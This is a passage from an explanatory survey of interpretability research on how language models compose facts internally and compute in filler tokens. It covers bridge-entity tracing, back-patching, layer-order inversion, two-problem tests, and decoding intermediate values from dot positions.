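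*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these errors by tracing the model's own neurons. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, so neuron circuits can be as compact as circuits of learned features. But the comparison used features from sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, whose features were more interpretable than neurons in Ameisen and colleagues' own tests. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention patterns when they calculate each neuron's influence.

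Frozen attention hides the most important step in some tasks. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the attention heads looked there. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise showed the model copying the letter B, but not how the model had selected that option.

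Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head's score for a pair of positions is, before normalisation,

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the vector at the receiving position, x_k is the vector at the source position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. In the multiple-choice example, they found heads that look for features marking a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

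The method still has gaps. An attention head's scores compete across positions, and the method doesn't automatically show why the head attended to one position over the others. It also uses sparse autoencoders in place of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. And error nodes kept Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had recognised the correct option.

The extended method did reveal a different way of handling addition. Asked whether 18+5=23, Haiku answers yes, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first computes the sum. At the 23, features for numbers five apart interact with the features for 5, and certain attention heads respond to the match. When the prompt has 6 instead of 5, other heads respond to the mismatch and Haiku answers no. A model can check a sum correctly without producing the subresult a researcher is looking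 for, so a test for subresults should require the model to give the sum itself.

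## Judging fact composition: one hop after another, or all at once

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model needs two facts: Stevie Wonder sang the song, and his mother was Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two look-ups, or hops. Claude 3.5 Haiku can estimate the size of a sum without computing its last digit, but here the second hop depends on the first, because no method can look up the singer's mother without identifying the singer.

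If "Lula" appears in a model's early layers before "Stevie Wonder" does, the model must have reached it another way. It may associate the song directly with Lula because the two appeared together in its training data. It may produce a common answer based on the wording of the question. Or it may look up the mothers of several likely singers before identifying the right one, much as a transformer can compute how a stretch of inputs would change every possible state of an automaton before it has the actual state. Only this last method reduces the depth needed by doing more work in parallel.

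Most studies examine the last token of the subject, here the song's title, and the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In this wording, both relations ("mother" and "singer") come before the title, so the title's last token is the first position that can have all the information needed for the answer.

### Evidence that models find the bridge entity first

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts. To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score for the start of "Stevie Wonder". They compared this with the score when the prompt named another song, such as "Thriller", or another relation, such as "a plagiarist of". The original wording gave the higher score about 70% of the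 time, against 50% by chance.

For the second hop, they strengthened the bridge entity in the model's vectors and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 60% of cases. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

These averages are modest, but the results varied widely. For up to 23% of the 52 types of question, the evidence for both hops appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models showed clearer signs of the first hop but not of the second. A serial interpretation also has trouble explaining why the 7B model's highest rate for the first hop, 71%, came from the output of the last layer, which is too late for a second hop. The experiments therefore show that models can use the bridge entity, but they don't establish when the models find it.

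Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked at the order directly in six Llama and Pythia models. They first removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or without the first relation. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes, which turns a vector into text, to find the first layer at which each entity appeared. The results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, were:

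| Entity and position | When the model answers correctly | When it answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at the subject | Found in 46% of cases, first at layer 8.9 on average | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| Correct answer, at the prompt's last token | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

On average, the bridge entity appeared at the subject before the answer appeared at the last token in all six models. When a model could recall both facts separately but still answered wrong, the bridge entity generally appeared later than it did for correct answers. This suggests that the model had too few useful layers left to reach the answer, although in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

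### Sending a late vector back to an early layer

A model that finds the bridge entity late may have no copy of the second fact in its remaining layers, as in Wang and colleagues' small composition model. Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test for this problem in large models. They recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers between the two could then process the vector again.

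Back-patching produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong. The highest figure was for Pythia 6.9B with the patch at the subject. Llama 3 8B reached 39% with the patch at the subject and 47% with it at the prompt's last token.

These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so each question may have had hundreds of chances, and the researchers identified the successful pair only afterwards. They acknowledge that this isn't a practical way to answer questions. Inserting vectors from unrelated prompts at the same pairs of layers could show how much the extra chances contribute.

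In Llama 2 13B, patches at the prompt's last token worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, which gives the model the most extra computation. Luck alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern. But in *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues argue that the late vector may help by strengthening the early layers' direct recall of the answer, without a second look-up from the bridge entity. Back-patching therefore shows that many failures come from where information arrives in the network, but it doesn't establish that the model was following a chain.

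### Instructions carried out at successive layers

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied two-step tasks instead of facts. It tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15 tasks, such as turning "fast" into "Slow", which requires finding the opposite and capitalising it. Each prompt had five examples showing only inputs and final outputs, so the model had to infer both steps.

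The researchers then blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. As they moved this layer up, the models typically first gave an intermediate answer, such as "slow", and then switched to the final one, "Slow". The models had therefore picked up one rule from the examples in lower layers than the other rule.

This experiment shows when a model learns the rules from the prompt, which isn't necessarily when it applies them. Evidence about when it applies them comes from the logit lens, where the intermediate answer scored highest in the middle layers and the final answer overtook it a few layers later.

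The researchers also averaged the vectors from two-step prompts and inserted the result into single-step prompts that contained no examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered an average of 66% of the improvement that examples normally give, using the best layer for each step. For the antonym task, it recovered 92% for finding opposites but only 24% for capitalising. One vector can carry information about both steps, though not equally well.

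In some of these tasks, neither step depends on the other. For example, whether to use a capital letter doesn't depend on which word the model finds, so the model could work out both at once. Choosing the last word in a list and giving its first letter is a true chain, because the letter depends on the word. If a model does the first kind of task in sequence, the order comes from how it learned the task, since the task doesn't require it.

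### Many candidate bridge entities at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, propose that models carry several possible bridge entities forward together. Their example is the first letter of the colour of a banana. A model might give some weight to yellow, brown and green in its middle layers, then turn these into y, b and g. They describe the second hop as a linear map:

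a₂ = Q a₁

The vector a₁ contains the logit-lens scores of all the candidate bridge entities in a middle layer, and a₂ contains the scores of the possible answers in the last layer. The matrix Q depends on the second relation but not on the subject. Suppose yellow has a score of 8, brown 5 and green 4. If Q passes each colour's score to its first letter, then y gets 8, b gets 5 and g gets 4.

To test this, they used 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. The vector a₁ held the scores of 117 countries. For each of 14 types of question, they estimated Q by linear regression on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. From about two thirds of the way through the models' layers, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in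 the answer scores on average (R² above 0.5). For the first digit of calling codes in Llama 2 13B, the country scores explained 86%.

A good linear fit doesn't show that the model calculates the answers from the countries. A person's name could activate "Italy" and "39" separately, and the two scores would still rise and fall together. Shalev and colleagues argue that this explanation is less plausible when several countries and their answers appear in the same order, but separate associations could produce that order too. They also say that their analysis doesn't show direct causality.

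The data make separate associations a serious possibility. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked the set of celebrity questions that these prompts come from. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a large public training corpus. The figure was 97% for calling codes and 100% for capitals.

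Invented names avoid this problem, since they can't have appeared with the answers. Shalev and colleagues fitted Q on real celebrities and applied it to 100 invented people. The mean R² fell but stayed above 0.3, and reached 0.61 for calling codes. This is better evidence for a general link between countries and their attributes. But an Italian-sounding name could still suggest Italy and its calling code separately, so the test doesn't establish causality either.

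Even if the linear map describes the real mechanism, it is parallel only in a limited sense. The candidates are alternative answers to the same part of the question, not subresults for different parts. The countries' scores rise in the middle layers and fall as the answers' scores rise, so the hops still happen one after the other. Processing many candidates at once would help the model handle uncertainty about the bridge entity, but it wouldn't save depth here.

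### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim against the serial account. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions. They kept only the questions for which the model answered correctly both on each individual fact and on the whole question, then used Patchscopes to find where each entity first appeared. They use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the final answer appears at the prompt's last token in a lower layer than the first bridge entity does at the subject.

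For Llama 3 8B, the average first layers were:

| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | Both after filtering within each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 and 11.53 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 and 7.44 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 and 5.10 |

The filter keeps only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs most similar to each question. On average, the answer appears before the bridge entity only for four-hop questions. Applying the same 10% cutoff across the whole dataset instead shrinks the four-hop gap to 0.17 layers, with the answer at layer 5.76 and the bridge entity at 5.93. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appears before the answer on average for two, three and four hops.

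Individual questions vary a lot around these averages. The answer appeared first in 37% of Llama's two-hop questions where both entities were readable, although the paper reports no inversion for two-hop questions. The share was 46% for three hops and 70% for four. These percentages cover fewer than half of the correctly answered two-hop and four-hop questions, and the four-hop figure comes from only 116 questions.

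### Whether the early answer matters

An early reading could be noise, since Patchscopes can output common entities by chance at shallow layers. If four-hop questions more often end in a common entity, their answers will seem to appear earlier. An experimenter can check this by counting how often the same outputs contain the answer to an unrelated question of the same type. Filtering outputs by similarity to the question doesn't fully replace this check, because a chance guess of the right type may also be similar to the question.

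The order in which entities appear at the last token also suggests guessing or association. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, before filtering, the three bridge entities first appear there at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1, and the answer at layer 4.2. The facts depend on one another in the opposite order. The model can't have worked through the chain backwards, since it can't look up an attribute of a person or place it hasn't identified. But it could guess the answer before using any of the facts when a question asks for a continent, because there are only a few possible answers.

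Even a real early answer may not affect what the model writes. Merin found a similar case in Qwen2.5-7B, where the bridge country was readable but unused.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested the vectors' influence. They ran each question with noise added to the subject, then copied the resulting vector at one position and layer into a normal run. The effect of the change is

IE = P_clean − P_patch

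where P_clean is the normal probability of the correct answer and P_patch is its probability after the change. In GPT-J, changing the early layers at the last tokens had a bigger effect than changing them at the subject, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker than at the subject.

This fits poorly with the idea that Llama relies on early answers. In Llama, the answer appears before the first bridge entity on average, but the early vectors at the last tokens matter less than they do in GPT-J, whose averages don't show this order. The test also can't identify what GPT-J uses. Adding noise to the subject removes everything that depends on it, so the affected vector could contain an early answer or just a copy of the subject.

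Liu and colleagues conclude that a model mixes several routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(hop 1) × … × P(hop n) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

where P(hop i) is the chance of getting hop i right given the previous entity. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, a two-hop chain succeeds 81% of the time and a four-hop chain 66%. Direct recall doesn't involve this product, so it could contribute relatively more to longer questions. The formula explains how inversion could become more common with more hops, but the paper doesn't estimate how often a model takes each route. The authors also describe their interpretation of the early answer, which they compare to intuition, as driven by hypothesis.

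### Questions with fewer shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions, to measure how well models compose facts without relying on a direct association between subject and answer. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also excluded answers that a model could guess without the subject, and responses that stated the bridge entity. A model's score is its accuracy on the remaining questions for which it knew both single facts.

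GPT-4o scored 92.8% with CoT and 7.6% without it. Without CoT, it scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but 5.7% when it was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar gap, 82.6% against 6.7%. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall scores mostly reflect those questions.

The country results are good evidence that the models combined facts they had learned separately. The exclusions can't be perfect, because nobody outside the companies can search the full training data. But Yang, Kassner and colleagues also used Google Search to check for pages with both names, and the high scores for certain types of question remained. The average score was about three times as high on similar questions without these controls, so a high score on ordinary two-hop questions can greatly overstate how often a model combines facts.

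OLMo 7B's training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 suitable two-hop questions for which the model had learned both single facts at some point in training. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. The sample is small, but checking the model's own training data rules out a memorised link between subject and answer more firmly than searching other companies' data can.

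None of these scores shows the order of the hops inside the model. An experiment on Mistral 7B partly links the scores to what happens inside, since Patchscopes found the bridge entity more often for countries than for years. So models seem to form a readable bridge entity more often for the questions they answer well. The evidence that models process candidates in parallel covers the same favourable case, because Shalev and colleagues used countries and say their method can't handle categories such as years, which lack clear single tokens.

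### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

Researchers can rule out hidden associations completely by inventing all the facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 facts about made-up entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question. The researchers then tested the models on new questions in which one or both hops used facts from that 5%.

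The model learned to answer when only the first hop used a reserved fact. It failed whenever the second hop used one, even though it could state that fact when asked for it alone. Wang and colleagues had found that reserved facts were unusable in composition, but in these results, the problem was in the second hop.

This pattern fits a serial computation, in which the upper layers need the second fact. If the model could look up the second fact for many candidates in its lower layers, it should have been able to use facts stored there. Its failures are evidence against parallel look-ups in this model.

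Patching supports the same account. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from another fact. In the same run, they replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so that the right answer couldn't already be stored there. As training went on, the model gave the right answer more often despite both replacements, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions also rose. The upper layers must have been combining the bridge entity with the second relation.

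They also explain why learning a fact on its own doesn't teach the upper layers to use it. In a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only need to pass it to the output. A linear map reproduced this later stage almost perfectly for single facts but did much worse for two-hop questions. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves share weights, as Wang and colleagues had done, accuracy on questions with a reserved second fact rose to 97% if the first fact was ordinary and 84% if it was also reserved. A GPT-style model with the same design reached 79% and 66% on natural-language facts from Wikidata.

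These small models were deliberately cut off from the associations a large pretrained model could use to answer a familiar question, so they don't show how such a model answers one. But the difficulty extends beyond invented facts. Zhang and colleagues cite Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) and Biran and colleagues for the finding that language models often struggle to combine facts they have stored.

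### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The experiment should use questions whose subject and answer don't appear together in training, with a country as the bridge entity. For instance, the question could ask for the national anthem of the country where a little-known university is. If the university is in Belgium, the experimenter could first record which other countries score highly in the early layers. France might be a likely candidate and Mongolia an unlikely one.

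The experimenter would then change only the directions that represent the country, leaving the university's name intact, and repeat this at each layer. A separate intervention would remove the directions that represent the early answer at the last token. The explanations predict different results:

| Intervention | Serial look-ups | Candidates looked up in parallel | Direct association |
|---|---|---|---|
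| Change Belgium to France | French anthem, if the change comes before the second look-up | French anthem, even if the change comes later | Belgian anthem |
| Change Belgium to Mongolia | Mongolian anthem, up to the same layer as for France | Mongolian anthem only if the change comes early | Belgian anthem |
| Remove the early answer at the last token | Little effect | Belgian anthem becomes less likely | Belgian anthem becomes less likely |

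The comparison between France and Mongolia is the most useful part. A model that looks up the anthem only after identifying the country should respond the same way to both changes, but one that has already looked up the anthems of likely countries could still switch to the French anthem at a layer where it is too late to find the Mongolian one. The experimenter should choose pairs of countries whose anthems the model recalls equally well. Otherwise, the model might find the French anthem faster just because that anthem is more familiar.

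The experimenter would also need to check for self-repair after removing an early answer. They could then compare two-hop and four-hop versions of the same questions to test whether the early answers that Liu and colleagues found have more influence in longer chains. They should change each bridge entity in the longer questions separately, since a model could recall one part of the chain directly and look up the rest in sequence.

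## Testing by behaviour: two problems at once, and filler tokens

Looking for bridge entities or partial sums requires access to a model's internal vectors, which companies don't provide for closed models. Behavioural tests need only the model's answers. An experimenter can give a model two independent problems at once and count the total steps it completes, or put meaningless tokens between a question and its answer and check whether the extra positions help. Recent work on filler tokens also includes measurements inside open-weight models.

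### Two problems in one answer

Suppose a model that has to answer immediately can do at most six dependent steps on a single problem. If it can work on two problems in parallel, it might manage five steps on each, or ten in total. If it has to work on them one after the other, the total should stay at about six.

Researchers ran this test on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, after fine-tuning it on examples of each task. In the main task, the prompt gives the value of a permutation f for every number from 1 to 30. The model has to apply f several times, as in f(f(f(f(3)))), and answer with a single token. After 900 training examples, GPT-3.5 could handle up to six applications, though its accuracy fell gradually as the number of applications increased. With seven or more, it did no better than guessing.

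In the two-problem version, GPT-3.5 had to compute sums such as f(f(x))+g(g(y)) using two permutations. It did so badly that the researchers cut the permutations from 30 numbers to 6 and added easier combinations to the training data. The model then solved f(x)+g(y) almost every time, but it never learned f(f(x))+g(g(y)), despite several attempts to make the task easier to learn. That expression takes fewer operations (four look-ups and an addition) than the six look-ups the model could do with one permutation, and its longest chain has only three steps.

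Arithmetic gave similar results. When additions and multiplications alternated, the model learned up to five operations on one pile of rocks. For the total of two piles, it partly learned problems with three operations on one pile and one on the other, and its accuracy was low with three and two. Counting the final addition, these problems take five and six operations, so the limit was about the same as for a single pile. The third task used sequences in which each new term combines earlier ones. In almost every variant, GPT-3.5 failed to add the third terms of two sequences, although each term is only one step from the numbers in the prompt.

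### Missing capacity or missing training

These failures don't necessarily mean that GPT-3.5 lacked the capacity for parallel work. With the small permutations, it did better than chance on x+g(g(y)) and f(x)+g(g(y)) but failed on their mirror images, f(f(x))+y and f(f(x))+g(y). Each expression has the same number of steps and the same depth as its mirror image, so a limit on either can't explain the difference, and the researchers don't know what does.

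GPT-3.5 also learned to add about 50 numbers, with no sign of a limit. Adding 50 numbers takes 49 additions, far more operations than it managed in any other task, so it probably added many of the numbers at once. It seems able to work in parallel when one simple method covers the whole task.

The comparison also assumes that the model applies a single permutation one step at a time. If it combined look-ups in pairs, as in pointer doubling, its six applications already included parallel work, and six overestimates its serial capacity.

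Another objection is that the fine-tuning could bring out an existing skill but not teach a new one. OpenAI doesn't explain how its fine-tuning service works, and the service may adjust only a small set of added parameters. The researchers replied that they wanted to bring out existing skills. They had also tried putting 50 examples in the prompt instead, and with those the model couldn't even do f(x)+g(y). So the test shows that GPT-3.5 hadn't learned to follow two chains of look-ups side by side, and that about a thousand examples didn't teach it to, though heavier training might have.

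The result is weak evidence about current models, which can do much more without writing out their reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of expressions with five to seven nested operations when it had to answer immediately. They discarded any answers in which a model reasoned in words, and discarding them can raise the score. Even so, a two-problem test for such a model would have to start from much longer chains.

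### What extra positions can and can't add

Filler tokens are a more flexible test for spare parallel capacity. The experimenter puts the same dots or numbers after every question, so they can't contain a hint about any particular answer. A model could use them to work on several parts of the question at the same time, as the tree-searching model did with its register tokens.

As in the padding theorem, filler tokens give a model more positions to compute in but no more layers, so they can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps it can carry out. If accuracy rises with filler, a natural explanation is that the model had too few positions without it.

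In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They replaced its written reasoning with strings of dots up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for each question. Accuracy didn't improve on any task and fell slightly on some.

Several of these tasks left little room for improvement. On the easier science questions, for example, the model scored 96% with or without written reasoning. Algebra problems were a better test, because reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, but dots didn't help there either. However, a word problem may consist mostly of steps that depend on earlier ones, in which case extra tokens would help little.

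### A task made for dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, therefore built tasks that need a lot of parallel work and little depth. In one of them, 3SUM, the input is a list of numbers with the same number of digits. The model has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero when it adds each digit position separately and drops the tens. One example has the inputs A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13.

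| Pair | Sum | Third number needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A and C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A and D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B and D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 00. With six dots, each can take one row of the table. In one layer the dot attends to its two inputs and adds them, and in the next it searches the list for a third number that brings the total to 00. The answer position then checks whether any dot has found one. Twelve inputs have 66 pairs, so they need more dots but no more layers.

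Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on this task. It reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. The gap widened as the lists grew to 12 inputs.

The model learned to use the dots only with very specific training. Some training examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots, which taught the model a method it could also carry out using dots. In another kind of written reasoning, the choice of each step depended on earlier results, as it often does when people reason. That kind can't be spread over dots, because the computation at one dot would need results that aren't yet finished at other dots.

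This may explain why language models at the time gained nothing from filler tokens. In most written reasoning, each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so a model trained on ordinary text would have to learn a parallel method by itself.

### A benefit without special training

Newer models do benefit from filler tokens without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt with showing this for several commercial models. In one of his tests, counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

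The same kind of filler also helped in mathematics, raising Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Repeating the problem worked about as well for that model and better for some weaker ones. Repetition also adds positions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the added positions, because the problem's early words appear again at positions that can attend to the whole problem.

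Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Each prompt included ten solved examples. The results differed greatly between models and tasks:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
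| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves many independent products of digits, while nested arithmetic has longer chains of dependent steps. Filler tokens helped DeepSeek and Llama only on multiplication, as we would expect if filler helps only with parallel work. But Claude gained about equally on both tasks. The nested expressions also contain independent brackets, so comparing the two tasks doesn't cleanly separate parallel work from serial work.

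Filler can look more useful than it is if the model also reasons in words when told not to. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write the filler, a count, before answering nested arithmetic questions, it reasoned in words in 61% of its outputs. After they discarded those outputs, accuracy was 67.4%, probably higher because the remaining questions were easier. When they supplied the filler and the start of the answer, the model almost never reasoned in words, and accuracy was 57.0%. About half of the apparent gain over the 45.8% baseline had come from selecting questions.

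### Filler that never receives the question

Filler placed before the question shouldn't help a model work on it, because the causal mask prevents the filler tokens from attending to the question. Claude Opus 4.5's results on multiplication fit this prediction. A string of "pause" tokens raised its accuracy by 8.9 points when placed after the question, but by only 1.6 when placed before it. Leaving out the sentence that mentioned the filler made no difference, so the model wasn't just following an instruction to think harder.

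However, a result from Qwen3-235B shows that this check isn't enough. Baherwani and colleagues gave the model multiplication problems without solved examples. Adding counting filler after the question raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, so those positions can't have computed anything about the problem. The filler may have helped by changing how later attention was distributed or by moving the answer further from the question.

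The choice of filler can matter more than the amount. In Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals reduced accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero, while Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 points. With the animals, the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers. If filler only provided room for computation, a list of animals should work about as well as a list of numbers.

An improvement with filler tokens therefore doesn't by itself show hidden computation, let alone parallel computation. The experimenter also has to show that the filler positions contain information specific to the question and that the model's answer depends on it.

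### Following a question through the dots

Brauer and colleagues did this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose four tasks with known intermediate results:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | Tungsten's atomic number plus carbon's | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
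| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

In the last task, the prompt defines several variables with meaningless names, and some of the variables aren't needed. One prompt sets bec to 50 and defines cad as twice bec minus 21, then asks for twice cad minus 29. The steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. All the numbers are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts. Kimi K2 got an easier version, so the two models' scores on this task aren't comparable.

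Dots, numbers and letters in order all helped by similar amounts on one-fact addition. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question didn't help on any of the tasks.

Attention patterns in DeepSeek V3 suggest that information travels from the question to the dots and from the dots to the answer, although a small direct connection between question and answer remains. Without filler, the answer position gives the question at most 15.8% of its attention, at layer 40. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the question's share at that layer falls to 3–4%, and the filler gets 13% with ten dots or 18% with a hundred. The filler positions attend to the question and to earlier filler.

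Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to find the intermediate values. In two-fact addition with ten dots, DeepSeek V3's readings most strongly favoured the first atomic number at the first few dots and the second at later dots. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer position. For tungsten and carbon, that would mean 74 at the early dots, 6 at the later ones and 80 at the end. The readings come from the upper half of the model's 60 or so layers, where the logit lens is more reliable. The same general pattern appeared in Kimi K2 and with longer strings of dots and counting filler.

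Without filler, the sum was also readable at the answer position, but the two addends were weaker and not clearly separated. The dots seem to let the model spread out values that it otherwise has to crowd into one or two positions.

### Transplanting what the dots contain

To test whether the answer depends on these values, Brauer and colleagues transplanted parts of the key–value (KV) cache, which stores the key and value vectors from each position that later attention heads use. They ran two questions, a target and a donor, then replaced the vectors saved at the target's filler dots with those from the donor. They left the target question itself unchanged.

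In one-fact addition, the donor and target added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place among DeepSeek V3's predictions, and the model output that answer in 13% of cases. In the system of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model output it in only 6.4% of cases. The transplant changed the target's answer in 34.7% of cases, so most of these changes disrupted the target's calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

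Two-fact addition allowed a more precise test, in which the donor and target shared one element and differed in the other. The researchers transplanted all 53 filler positions, only those where the logit lens often showed the differing addend, or only the remaining positions.

| Differing addend | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
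| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 that show it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | 41 others | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 that show it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | 37 others | 12 | 0.2% |

A few positions had most of the effect for each addend, and they were the same ones identified with the logit lens. This is good evidence that the dots hold two separate pieces of information and that the answer depends on both.

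It is less clear what those pieces are. A position that favours 74 may also contain the word "tungsten", and the transplant moves everything available from that position, so a later layer could look up the atomic number again. A donor with the same number from a different source, such as an age of 74, would help to separate the finished fact from the element's name.

The transplants also changed only one addend at a time. Taking the first addend from one donor and the second from another would be closer to the double patch in the factorial experiment.

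### Decoding the hidden values without labels

The researchers knew which numbers to look for in these experiments, so Brauer and colleagues built an automatic decoder to test what someone without the answers could recover. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60 and subtracts each token's average score over many questions to remove tokens that are always prominent. It adds up the remaining scores and gives the top 50 tokens to another language model, the judge, which guesses the hidden values without seeing the question or the answer.

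When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, its top two guesses included the correct values for 82–94% of the questions that the models had answered correctly. Without a judge, the top two tokens of the relevant type included them for 35–85%. For example, in two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, both addends were in the top two for 35.2% of questions without the judge and 82.3% with it.

The judge might have been guessing from context, so the researchers altered its list of tokens. When they kept only the numbers, accuracy fell to 36.4%. When they kept the words but replaced the two addends with random numbers, it fell to 39.2%. The judge needed both the numbers and related words, such as the names of elements. When it received the list from a different question, it almost never found the right pair.

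The decoder needs no training or labelled examples, but the judge's instructions specify how many numbers to name. The tasks' intermediate results also fit into a few tokens, which favours the method. The high scores show that the values are readable at the dots, but not in which layers they formed, because the decoder adds up the scores from all the layers it uses.

### Both facts present, but no sum

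The same readings can show where a calculation went wrong. With ten dots, DeepSeek V3's wrong answers to two-fact questions had these features:

| Among the top two numbers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both addends | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| The correct sum | 21.7% | 2.0% |

In many of its failures, the model had found both atomic numbers but not their correct sum. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The addends were more visible in wrong answers partly because the sum wasn't taking up one of the top two places, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model recalled them better.

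The sum is the answer, so a model about to answer wrongly would rarely have the correct sum at the top of its late layers, and its absence there adds little information. The presence of both addends is more informative, because it makes a failure to recall the facts unlikely in those cases. The model may never have added the two numbers, or it may have added them incorrectly. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether a nearby wrong sum appears in place of the correct one.

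Either way, the problem lies in the combining step. If a model already has both facts, more room to look them up won't help much. For some questions about capitals, however, the decoder found the city less often when the answer was wrong, so some of those failures probably came from failed recall.

### Why a chain of equations gained the most

Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score by 30 points on the equations, where each step depends on the previous one, but by only three on two-fact addition, where the two look-ups are independent. If filler helped only with parallel work, two-fact addition should have benefited most.

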